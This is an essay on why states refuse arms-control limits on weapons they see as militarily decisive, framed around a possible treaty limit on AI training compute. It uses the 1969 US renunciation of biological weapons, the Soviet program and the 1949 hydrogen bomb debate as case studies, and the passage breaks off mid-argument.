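# Decisive military value and the refusal to limit AI development

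## What makes a weapon hard to give up

Arms control consists of formal or tacit agreements that restrict how states research, build, deploy or use weapons. Its modern form dates to 1868, when a group of governments met in St Petersburg and banned small exploding bullets. Since then, most states have renounced poison gas, and many have renounced lasers that blind people permanently. But the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, and early attempts to protect cities from bombing and merchant ships from submarines collapsed in wartime. Lawyers and political scientists who compare these cases find that governments tend to give up weapons they think add little and keep those they think win wars.

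Past refusals to give up weapons may help predict whether states would limit advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose states draft a treaty that forbids anyone to train an AI model above a stated size, with no defense exemption for military and intelligence programs. Would a government sign if it believed that models above that size will decide wars? The answer depends on whether states refused past limits because they believed the weapons were valuable, or for some other reason that happened to coincide with that belief.

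### Terms

Perceived military utility is what a government believes a weapon would add to its ability to deter, fight or win, whether or not the belief is correct. A marginal program is one the government believes adds little. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, give the example of the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, whose serrated edge was meant for sawing wood and reportedly caused grievous wounds. Germany withdrew it without a treaty after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers who carried one.

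A program is redundant when the government believes it is powerful but another force already does its job. A laser that blinds permanently can disable enemy troops, but so can one that dazzles them temporarily. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) points out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that states give up a weapon more easily when they have another means to the same end. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, can likewise make other deterrents redundant.

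A decisive weapon is one that a government believes can settle a war or a rivalry and has no adequate substitute. The standard case is the atomic bomb of 1945. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, calls its use against Japan an unprecedented example of a single weapon altering, or at least greatly shortening, a war. Writers on AI now commonly use the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for something larger, a lead big enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The American atomic monopoly fell short of that, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

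Some restraints on weapons are riskier for a state to accept than others. Rules on use let a state keep a weapon but restrict when commanders may fire it, as the Hague Convention of 1907 did when it forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. A cap limits the number, size or quality of the weapons a state keeps; the New START treaty did this for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. A development limit restricts research, testing or building before a weapon exists in usable form, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes one on its non-nuclear members. Renunciation means giving up a weapon or program altogether, by treaty or unilaterally. A government that has accepted a rule on use still has the weapon and can break the rule as soon as a war turns against it, while one that has kept to a development limit may need years to catch up.

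### What a training limit restricts

A training limit is a development limit for AI that forbids or restricts training models above a stated amount of computation or level of capability. These models contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as the next word. Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs a passage through the model, compares the predicted next word with the actual one, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for good answers or finished tasks. All of this is arithmetic, so engineers can measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation for the main stage is six operations per parameter for each token,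 which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a treaty can set its limit at a figure like this.

Limits on computation appeal to treaty designers because software is hard to inspect. A "smart" missile can look exactly like a dumb one, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Chips are physical objects, and the supply chain for advanced ones has a few chokepoints. Scharre and Lamberth therefore list restrictions on large-scale computing among the possible routes to control, provided that states can observe or track it. They also note that developers need less computation for the same result as methods improve, so a fixed limit allows stronger models each year. A limit on capability would more directly address what governments fear, but a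 model has to be trained before it can be tested.

### Military value against horribleness

Watts reviewed the history of weapons law, from poison and the crossbow to cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, to find which properties of weapons led states to accept or resist regulation. He identified six: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how much it disrupts the existing order of power, and its public notoriety. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important, and he divides it into two forms. Some weapons can reach enemies that were previously out of reach, which is why states refused to give up aircraft and submarines. Others bring dominance or victory, and he thinks states would resist regulation of any new weapon with war-winning power comparable to that of nuclear weapons as firmly as they have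 resisted regulation of nuclear weapons themselves.

Crootof looked only at bans, and counted a ban as successful if states both enacted it and limited their use of the weapon. Her eight traits overlap with Watts's. Two concern the harm a weapon does (needless suffering, and effects that nobody can aim or control), and two concern its usefulness (whether it is ineffective, and whether other means can achieve the same military end). The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier regulation to build on, public campaigning, and commitment from the states that matter. She assigns no weights, but most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and were, at the time, the only way to do a certain job, which is very nearly the definition of a decisive weapon. Her main addition is the point about substitutes, which Watts does not list separately. When she combined the two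 lists in a piece for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, ineffectiveness and the existence of other means came first.

Scharre and Lamberth reorganized both lists into two tests. One of them, desirability, weighs a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness, which for them includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and danger to political order or to stability in a crisis. Their best example compares nuclear weapons with gas. Nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible, yet states have largely given up gas, while disarmament campaigners have never come close to getting them to give up nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this difference to the greater military value of nuclear weapons.

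States may want a restraint that isn't feasible. To be feasible, it needs a clear line that states can keep to in practice, a way for them to check on one another, and the participation of every country that matters. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre give the example of an old rule that a submarine must surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to follow the rule at first in the First World War, but found that it left submarines exposed even to lightly armed merchant ships. States can also agree to limit weapons they value highly. Washington and Moscow signed intricate caps on missiles that both prized, helped by the fact that only two parties had to agree and that the rules applied in peacetime. A government might therefore refuse a limit on AI training because it prizes the models or because it expects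 its rival to cheat, and better inspection would remove only the fear of cheating.

Decisive military value gives states a reason to ban a weapon as well as a reason to keep it. Scharre and Lamberth define desirability as a state's wish to keep a weapon for itself, balanced against its wish to restrain its adversaries. A decisive weapon strengthens both wishes. A government that expects to lose a race for such a weapon should want a ban, and the more decisive it believes the weapon to be, the more it should want one. Watts finds many attempts at such bans by powers with a position to protect, from the medieval church's ban on the crossbow to Britain's efforts against the submarine, but few if any that worked. They probably failed because the states that stood to gain from the new weapon had no reason to agree.

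Weapons that nobody has yet built are a harder case for all three accounts. States have sometimes been willing to forgo what they do not own. Lamberth and Scharre count blinding lasers, nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon among the successful pre-emptive bans, and suggest that such bans are easier when no army depends on the weapon. But uncertainty about how well a weapon will work also gives governments a reason to keep their options open. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that select their own targets and found mixed evidence. He judged that resistance to regulation would prevail, mainly because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be. He also grants that politics, religion, timing and even personalities can override anything about the weapon itself.

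### Three other explanations

One rival explanation concerns where beliefs about a weapon's usefulness come from. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 2014, first published in 1996) attributes these beliefs to the organizational culture of the armed services, meaning the habits and convictions about how to fight that officers absorb in their careers. Legro tested the idea on wartime decisions about force, where one would least expect culture to matter. Of the three kinds of warfare he compared in the Second World War (submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas), restraint held only for gas. A service that dislikes a weapon does not train with it or stock it, so it is poorly prepared to use the weapon when a minister asks.

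If Legro is right, two governments with the same technology and the same enemy will value a weapon differently when their armed services have different traditions, and either may badly misjudge its usefulness. If utility alone explained which weapons governments keep, there would be no reason to expect this. But even in Legro's account, governments keep the weapons they believe are useful.

A taboo could keep states from using a weapon despite its military value. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in their chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, edited by Peter Katzenstein, argue that taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons restrained leaders independently of their fear of retaliation. If so, leaders should hold back even when using the weapon would bring an advantage and the victim could not retaliate. Some evidence fits this prediction. Objections to poison in war are more than two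 thousand years old, and Scharre and Lamberth find no clear reason why death by poison should be worse than other deaths in battle. The law even forbids armies from using riot-control agents on enemy soldiers, though police may use them on crowds.

Other evidence fits this account poorly. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War but never against powers that could retaliate in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who could not retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A limit on AI training faces a more serious difficulty, because a taboo on using a weapon does not necessarily extend to possessing it. The nuclear powers have not exploded a bomb in war since 1945, but they have kept their arsenals.

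Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep. High compliance with little enforcement therefore doesn't show that enforcement matters little, as other scholars had concluded. They judge cooperation by its depth, meaning how far a treaty's requirements differ from what the state would have done without it. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II allowed land-based missiles with several warheads to increase by 40 percent, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The later START agreement cut delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent,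 but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom hesitate to count it as deep because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was gone.

They also show why depth is hard to reach, with a model in which two countries agree to cut tariffs. Write G for what a country gains by cheating for one period, L for what it loses in each period of punishment, n for the number of such periods, and δ for the weight that it gives each period relative to the one before. The treaty holds if

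G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating (G) rises faster than the loss from each period of punishment (L), so the punishment has to last longer. With tariffs that start at 100 percent and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a cut of 5 percent needs two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The model was built for trade, but it extends easily to weapons. With a decisive weapon, G is enormous, and a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage by cheating may never face the punishment.

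Both this explanation and the one from utility predict that states will agree to give up marginal weapons, since dropping a useless weapon barely changes a state's plans. They differ on weapons that officials valued and had money to build. Downs and colleagues would allow for a deep agreement on such a weapon if enforcement were heavy enough, while a strict reading of the utility explanation implies that states would refuse regardless of enforcement.

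### Reading value back from the outcome

The claim that states keep the weapons they consider decisive can't be tested if we infer what a state thought of a weapon from whether it kept it. This problem arises in the literature on bans. Crootof treats the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a possible exception to the rule that effective weapons survive, since the United States had long insisted on the mines' military value and still moved toward compliance. In the same passage she cites Bonnie Docherty, who explains the treaty's success partly by the mines' declining usefulness. The treaty can therefore count as an exception to the rule or an instance of it, depending on whose estimate of the mines' value one accepts and when they made it.

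The remedy is to judge how much military value officials saw in a weapon from what they wrote before deciding whether to give it up, in staff studies, budget requests, minutes and war plans. Later speeches and memoirs deserve less weight, because a leader who has given up a weapon has good reason to call it useless. The earlier papers are also biased, since a service that wants money for a weapon will praise it and a competing service will criticize it. Disagreements within a government are therefore often more informative than its agreed position. The papers also need to show whether officials expected verification to work and how they expected rivals to behave. Otherwise, a government that refused limits out of distrust may be mistaken for one that refused because it valued the weapon. The strongest evidence against the utility explanation would be a government that gave up a weapon it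 had the means to build, even though its own officials had written that the weapon would decide wars.

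## Biological weapons: given up by Washington, expanded by Moscow

Papers of this kind survive for the American decision of 1969 to give up biological weapons, which spread living organisms that cause disease. Officials debated the weapons' value in secret, and their minutes and staff studies date from before the president decided. The United States had worked on the weapons since 1942. According to Jonathan Tucker's review essay *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), by the late 1960s the Army had two lethal bacteria, anthrax and tularemia, three microbes meant to incapacitate people, usually without killing them, and two toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce.

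### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's secretary of defense, started the process on 30 April 1969 by asking Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review by the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials. Laird wrote that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programs, the policy behind them and the government's public posture. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, notes that Laird expected public criticism to grow. On 28 May Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, ordered the agencies to study the foreign threat, the usefulness of both kinds of weapon, the circumstances in which the United States might use them, and the options for arms control.

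The work went to a committee from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies. Defense wanted more time to settle its position, and Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 30 October the Council's Review Group, chaired by Kissinger, spent ninety minutes on a draft. The committee finished its revised report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November, and the full Council discussed it on 18 November.

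Kissinger had put three choices to the Review Group. The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents, to deter, retaliate and perhaps strike first. It could keep only incapacitating agents. Or it could limit itself to research, on both offense and defense or on defense alone. Laird's office recommended research on defense alone, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

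Nixon announced the result on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed the same day, committed the United States to renounce all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, and to confine its program to defensive research. Laird was to propose how to dispose of the stocks. Researchers could still study how an agent might be used offensively when they needed to know what to defend against. Nixon took this step before any treaty existed and did not make it depend on the Soviet Union doing the same.

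Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons left the status of toxins unsettled, because bacteria make them but they do not multiply in the body as germs do. According to the documents that Wampler collected, the stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin from staphylococcus bacteria. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought toxins counted as chemicals, and Nixon had just decided to keep chemical weapons. The Defense Department wanted to look for a way to make toxins without bacteria. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins regardless of how they were made, although they thought only the incapacitating one was worth further research. On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, however they were made.

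### What officials thought the weapons were worth

The National Security Council staff gave the Review Group a summary of the case against lethal biological agents. Retaliating with them would be slow, because Americans might not notice a biological attack for some time, a counterattack would take time to deliver, and the germs would then have to infect people. Nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make germs superfluous. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitating agents seemed to offer an advantage only to a side that struck first at an unprepared enemy with no means of escalating. The staff had poor countries in mind. They knew of no nation that considered biological weapons an important part of its security.

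Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy presented the Joint Chiefs' case, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He said that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population. Kissinger asked why the United States would need them if it was already using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. He also warned that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

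Vannoy described how incapacitating agents could be used in an attack on an island. One agent in the American stock would cause a high fever within two to four days. The fever would last a week to ten days, leaving the defenders in poor shape to resist a landing. He acknowledged that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and those already ill. He also argued that a purely defensive program made little sense, because researchers needed offensive weapons to test defenses against.

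Scientists in and around the government were unimpressed. Vincent McRae, of the White House Office of Science and Technology, told the Review Group that officials had little data on how well biological weapons would work, even on an island. He thought commanders would rarely choose them because infections take time to incubate and affect people differently. That summer the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks, and on 22 October DuBridge urged Kissinger to accept the advice. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had also sent Kissinger studies that argued, in Wampler's summary, that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use for the United States.

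Spending and stocks are a check on this testimony because they show what the services had been willing to pay for. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group put the cost of the whole biological program at 36.4 million dollars a year, mostly for research and testing, and the cost of chemical programs, including tear gas, herbicides and protective equipment, at 172 million. The military had eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents and no missiles to deliver them. It had approved a warhead for the Sergeant missile but had never produced it in quantity. Tucker describes a larger arsenal, with large volumes of agent loaded into bomblets and spray tanks at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. But Vannoy, who had every reason to make the program look valuable, told the Review Group that the United States had no militarily significant quantities of lethal agents. The stocks Laird listed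 for destruction in July 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax.

The services seem to have treated biological weapons as a sideline well before Nixon gave them up. Kissinger noticed their low priority and called it a form of tacit arms control. Legro's argument about military culture would lead one to expect this, since most officers had built neither plans nor careers around the weapon. The Joint Chiefs could still defend it as a cheap hedge against surprise, a much weaker claim than that it might win a war. The interagency committee listed the hedge among the arguments for keeping lethal agents.

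### Why chemical weapons survived

In the same memorandum that ended the biological program, Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The stockpile held about 30,000 tons of agent. About 13,000 tons was mustard, the blistering agent used in the First World War, and the rest was nerve agent.

Officials saw a battlefield use for chemical weapons. Nerve agents take effect very quickly. If Soviet troops attacked with gas, responding in kind would force them to wear the same masks and heavy clothing as their victims and slow them down equally. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group also presented the argument that chemical weapons offered a middle option, since a conventional response might be too weak and a nuclear one too dangerous. The Soviet chemical threat was also better documented than the biological one. The committee reported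 good indications that Soviet plans for general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets to be chemical, while the CIA's Edward Proctor told the Review Group that he had no information on Soviet plans for biological weapons.

Nuclear weapons could have made gas redundant as well. Kissinger said he found it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the enemy attacked Western Europe, and the main argument the committee listed against keeping gas was that other weapons, including nuclear ones, were sufficient. But officials disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were an adequate substitute for gas, whereas only the Joint Chiefs had pressed that doubt about biological weapons. A few years later the NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group, an interagency panel on the chemical weapons posture, was still unsure, writing that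 nuclear weapons "may or may not be as credible a deterrent" to chemical attack as a chemical reply.

This comparison is unusually clean because Nixon made both choices at once, with the same Congress, the same war in Vietnam and the same adversary. Public anger should have pushed him harder against chemical weapons than biological ones. In 1968 an open-air nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep. The transport and storage of chemical munitions was controversial at home, and American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam. Yet he gave up the biological weapons and kept the chemical ones, as the difference in their perceived usefulness would predict.

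Nixon kept chemical weapons but spent about as little on them as he could. The Joint Chiefs wanted eight tons of chemical agent per division per day, enough, with conventional weapons, to destroy the forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the National Security Council's briefing for the meeting, put the cost of full-scale chemical retaliation at two to three billion dollars or more. Laird's office thought deterrence required much less, since the Soviet Union could never be sure what the United States had. It wanted no new production until engineers had developed binary weapons, which keep two fairly harmless chemicals apart until after firing. The United States had already promised not to use lethal gas first, and Nixon extended that promise to incapacitating gas.

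### Useless or redundant

Nixon publicly called biological weapons unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned of global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". In 1964 the United States ran twenty night trials in the mid-Pacific, in which a Skyhawk attack aircraft released clouds of infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, covering more than 1,900 square miles if the area is treated as a rectangle. Tucker adds that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so none could have started a global epidemic. When Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe would spread to the east, Vannoy did not mention this and answered that the population could be prepared.

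The trials don't settle whether the weapon was militarily useful. A steady breeze over open sea is a favorable setting, and the tests on monkeys showed only that the bacteria stayed infectious, not that an enemy army would fall ill in time to affect a battle. Even a weapon that can kill a city's population may be of little use in battle. The interagency committee wrote that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but it was less sure that the effects could be controlled. In its report, the committee listed uncertainty over the area of effect as an argument against lethal agents, but added in a footnote that test results suggested the agents were controllable except in a strategic attack.

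"Marginal" therefore describes the incapacitating agents fairly well, since they offered a possible advantage in a few landings against weak opponents and had serious political drawbacks. It is the wrong word for the lethal agents. Nobody at the Review Group disputed Vannoy's claim that these would devastate a civilian population. The objection was that the United States already had nuclear weapons for that purpose, and that they worked immediately and had effects planners understood better. The lethal program was redundant in the sense defined earlier. Vannoy partly conceded this when he warned about nuclear limits, because he was describing a world in which nuclear weapons had become scarce.

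The redundancy of biological weapons also explains how Washington could give them up without any means of checking on Moscow. Vannoy told the Review Group that, without inspections on the ground, the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether another country could produce biological weapons, and Proctor agreed. If a biological attack had to be answered in kind, this would have been a strong reason to keep the weapons. The committee's report said that a lethal biological force might help to deter a biological attack, or might not be needed for that. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs was willing to do without one. If nuclear weapons could deter such an attack, an undetected Soviet stockpile would not leave the United States defenseless. The case is good evidence that a government will renounce a terrible weapon when it has another that does the same job, but much weaker evidence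 of what it would do with the other weapon.

### Vietnam, Congress and cheap copies

Nixon had other reasons to end the program. Tucker suggests that defense planners feared biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", which hostile countries could build cheaply to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon deliberately misled other governments when he called the weapons unpredictable, hoping to persuade them that biological weapons were not worth the effort. If that were the whole story, the case would show the opposite, that the United States gave up a weapon because it worked too well.

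The secret papers partly support this. The Review Group agreed that countries could acquire a biological capability before a nuclear one. The interagency committee wrote that states with even a limited industrial base could get crude weapons at modest cost. One argument it listed for a treaty was that if the United States gave up its lethal agents, it would benefit from having others promise the same. But officials also expressed the doubts about military use in these papers, where they had no foreign audience to mislead. The motive also depends on having other powerful weapons. A country with a large nuclear arsenal loses little by giving up germ weapons and gains if they stay rare, while a country with no other way to threaten a great power might reasonably decide it would lose more than it gained. Unlike most of the established powers in Watts's history that tried to ban a threatening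 weapon, the United States destroyed its own stock first.

The Vietnam War does more to explain how Nixon presented the decision than what he decided. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there, and Tucker thinks Nixon may have hoped to deflect the criticism while staying free to modernize the chemical arsenal. The Decision Memorandum did exempt tear gas and herbicides from the renunciation of first use. Nixon clearly wanted credit, too. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such results because Johnson lacked the confidence of the people and world leaders.

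Congress was also putting pressure on the chemical and biological weapons programs. On 19 November, six days before the announcement, a military procurement act became law that restricted transporting these weapons and testing them in the open air, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). House and Senate negotiators had also cut the programs' research budget by 10.5 million dollars, or about 11 percent. Pressure of this kind helps explain why Laird wanted a review in 1969 rather than five years later. But it applied to both programs, so it cannot explain why Nixon treated them differently.

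### The convention and the Soviet program

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, and its own draft relied on each state to police itself. Moscow later accepted a separate treaty, and in 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The convention therefore limits development as well as renouncing the weapons themselves. It has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

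The Review Group had foreseen how hard inspection would be. G. Warren Nutter, from the Defense Department, said it was hard to distinguish offensive from defensive research. Kissinger observed that without intrusive inspections the United States could not tell whether a plant was making biological agents, let alone for what purpose. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed arguments for and against the British treaty. One argument against it was that if Washington accepted an unverifiable treaty here, it would find it harder to resist one elsewhere. One argument in favor was that a country that had already cut its program back to research would be no less secure inside the treaty than outside it. By the measure that Downs and colleagues use, the convention was shallow for Washington, which had already done most of what it required, but would have been deep for Moscow.

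Moscow did not comply with the convention. The Soviet program began in 1928, and Tucker writes that it eventually dwarfed all the others. In the early 1970s, around the time it joined the convention, the government began a large secret expansion, much of it through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization for pharmaceutical and biological research. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, put its staff at more than 30,000 at its height. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons program of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

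Alibek described two main uses for the weapons. Soviet planners wanted lethal agents such as smallpox, plague and anthrax for attacks on distant cities, including American ones. They wanted agents that would disable large numbers of people and overwhelm hospitals for attacks on targets well behind the front. Scientists also tried to breed strains that would resist antibiotics. Like the Americans, Soviet planners did not expect much from germs at the front line, where they would act too slowly. The two sides disagreed over whether a slow weapon against cities and rear areas was worth having in addition to nuclear missiles.

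One explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Wampler writes that they had grounds for suspicion, because a retired American general had claimed in 1964 that sprayed brucellosis bacteria could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and because the American defensive program left room for offensive research. The CIA had also kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, against Nixon's orders. But the public learned of that stock in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the disclosure could have confirmed Soviet suspicions without causing them. Alibek said he believed in a hidden American program until he toured former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991.

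Ambitious scientists seem to have mattered as well. According to Alibek, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded military and political leaders in the early 1970s that new genetic engineering techniques could produce far better weapons and that the Soviet Union was falling behind. Soviet biology had suffered from decades of political interference, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. In Washington, by contrast, the scientists closest to the president had argued against biological weapons.

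The American renunciation may even have made the Soviet program more attractive, since a secret weapon is worth more when the other side has given up its own, but this is guesswork. Historians have no Soviet minutes comparable to those of the Review Group, and much of what they know about motives comes from people who left the program. The size of the program alone does not show how much Soviet leaders valued the weapons. Both governments had large nuclear arsenals, so Soviet leaders could have judged biological weapons redundant on much the same grounds as American leaders did. They did not, so the judgment depended on who was making it as well as on what was in the arsenal.

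American officials suspected little of this. In 1969 the interagency committee judged that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop an offensive capability, but thought it unlikely to open a strategic attack with germs. Ed Regis, whose history of the American program Tucker was reviewing, later called Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union cheated. Tucker finds that too harsh, and thinks many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. The United States was also less exposed than Regis implies, because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack throughout the two decades of Soviet cheating. If the United States had given up a weapon with no substitute, cheating on that scale might have decided the rivalry.

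## Nuclear weapons: the American hydrogen bomb and the Swedish bomb

In 1949 American officials had to judge whether their atomic bombs could do the job of a far more powerful weapon that nobody had yet built. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and can release hundreds of times more energy. The United States developed the hydrogen bomb against the advice of its senior nuclear scientists. Sweden prepared for more than twenty years to build fission bombs, then signed a treaty promising not to.

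### The scientists' advice

American surveillance aircraft found proof of a Soviet atomic explosion in September 1949. According to the official history, Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998), the Soviet Union had moved faster than Washington expected, and a secret argument began over how to respond. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. One of its members, Lewis Strauss, raised the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, in a memorandum to his fellow commissioners. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) he took credit for starting the debate. The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

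The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officers, and reported that none of its members would endorse a high-priority program to develop the hydrogen bomb. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more fissionable material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and support for "boosters", fission bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to increase their power.

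The committee's doubts about the Super were partly technical. The bomb would need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors, and designers poorly understood how the device would behave at extreme temperatures and pressures. Only a test explosion would show whether a design worked, and it might take many tests. Even so, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once engineers solved the ignition problem, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Only the capacity of the aircraft would limit the bomb's size, and delivery by ship or submarine would remove that limit.

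All the members hoped that the weapon could be avoided, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself and explained their reasons in two annexes. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it, including Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant, and Lee DuBridge, who twenty years later would advise Nixon to give up biological weapons. The six wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They thought the United States could set an example of limits on total war by holding back.

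The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in even stronger terms, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted to make American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president declare it wrong to begin such a program and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because physical instruments would very probably detect a test. The detection of the Soviet explosion weeks earlier gave them some reason for confidence.

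In their annex, the majority argued that if the Soviet Union used a Super against the United States, a reprisal with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as one with Supers. In theirs, Fermi and Rabi likewise thought that the stockpile gave the United States adequate means of retaliation, so both groups considered the hydrogen bomb redundant in the sense used earlier.

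The majority's own figures help to explain this. Its members expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. An explosion spreads in three dimensions, while a city lies on a surface, so the damaged area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, and 1,000 times the energy damages about 100 times the area. Twenty to 100 atomic bombs could therefore damage as large an area as one Super. They might even do it more efficiently, since few cities covered the hundreds of square miles that a Super could destroy. But many more aircraft would have to get through enemy defenses to deliver a hundred bombs than to deliver one. The claim also assumed that enough American bombers would survive a Soviet attack to carry out the reprisal.

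### A rival's sole possession

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave their view to the secretary of defense on 23 November. Their first conclusion was that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a thermonuclear (fusion) weapon if the United States did not. They considered it imperative to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible, since the answer would affect defense planning, preparations for retaliation and foreign policy. In their opinion, these considerations decisively outweighed the social, psychological and moral objections. They also warned that an American decision to hold back would not stop anyone else.

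The Chiefs expected more modest benefits from owning the weapon. It might deter war, and it would make planning more flexible. A number of thermonuclear weapons could also replace a larger number of fission bombs and, at high yields, would damage more area for the same ore and factory capacity. The Chiefs and the scientists largely agreed about the facts of this substitution, which implied that many fission bombs could also replace a few thermonuclear weapons. They disagreed over whether the United States could safely depend on fission bombs when only its enemy had the larger weapon.

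A government can therefore decide to build a weapon that it does not expect to find very useful. Let p be the chance that a rival builds the weapon if one's own side does not, and L the extra loss from facing it without having one too. Let A be the advantage of being the sole owner, and C the full cost of building, including the moral cost and any hostility it provokes. Building is worthwhile if

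pL + (1 − p)A > C

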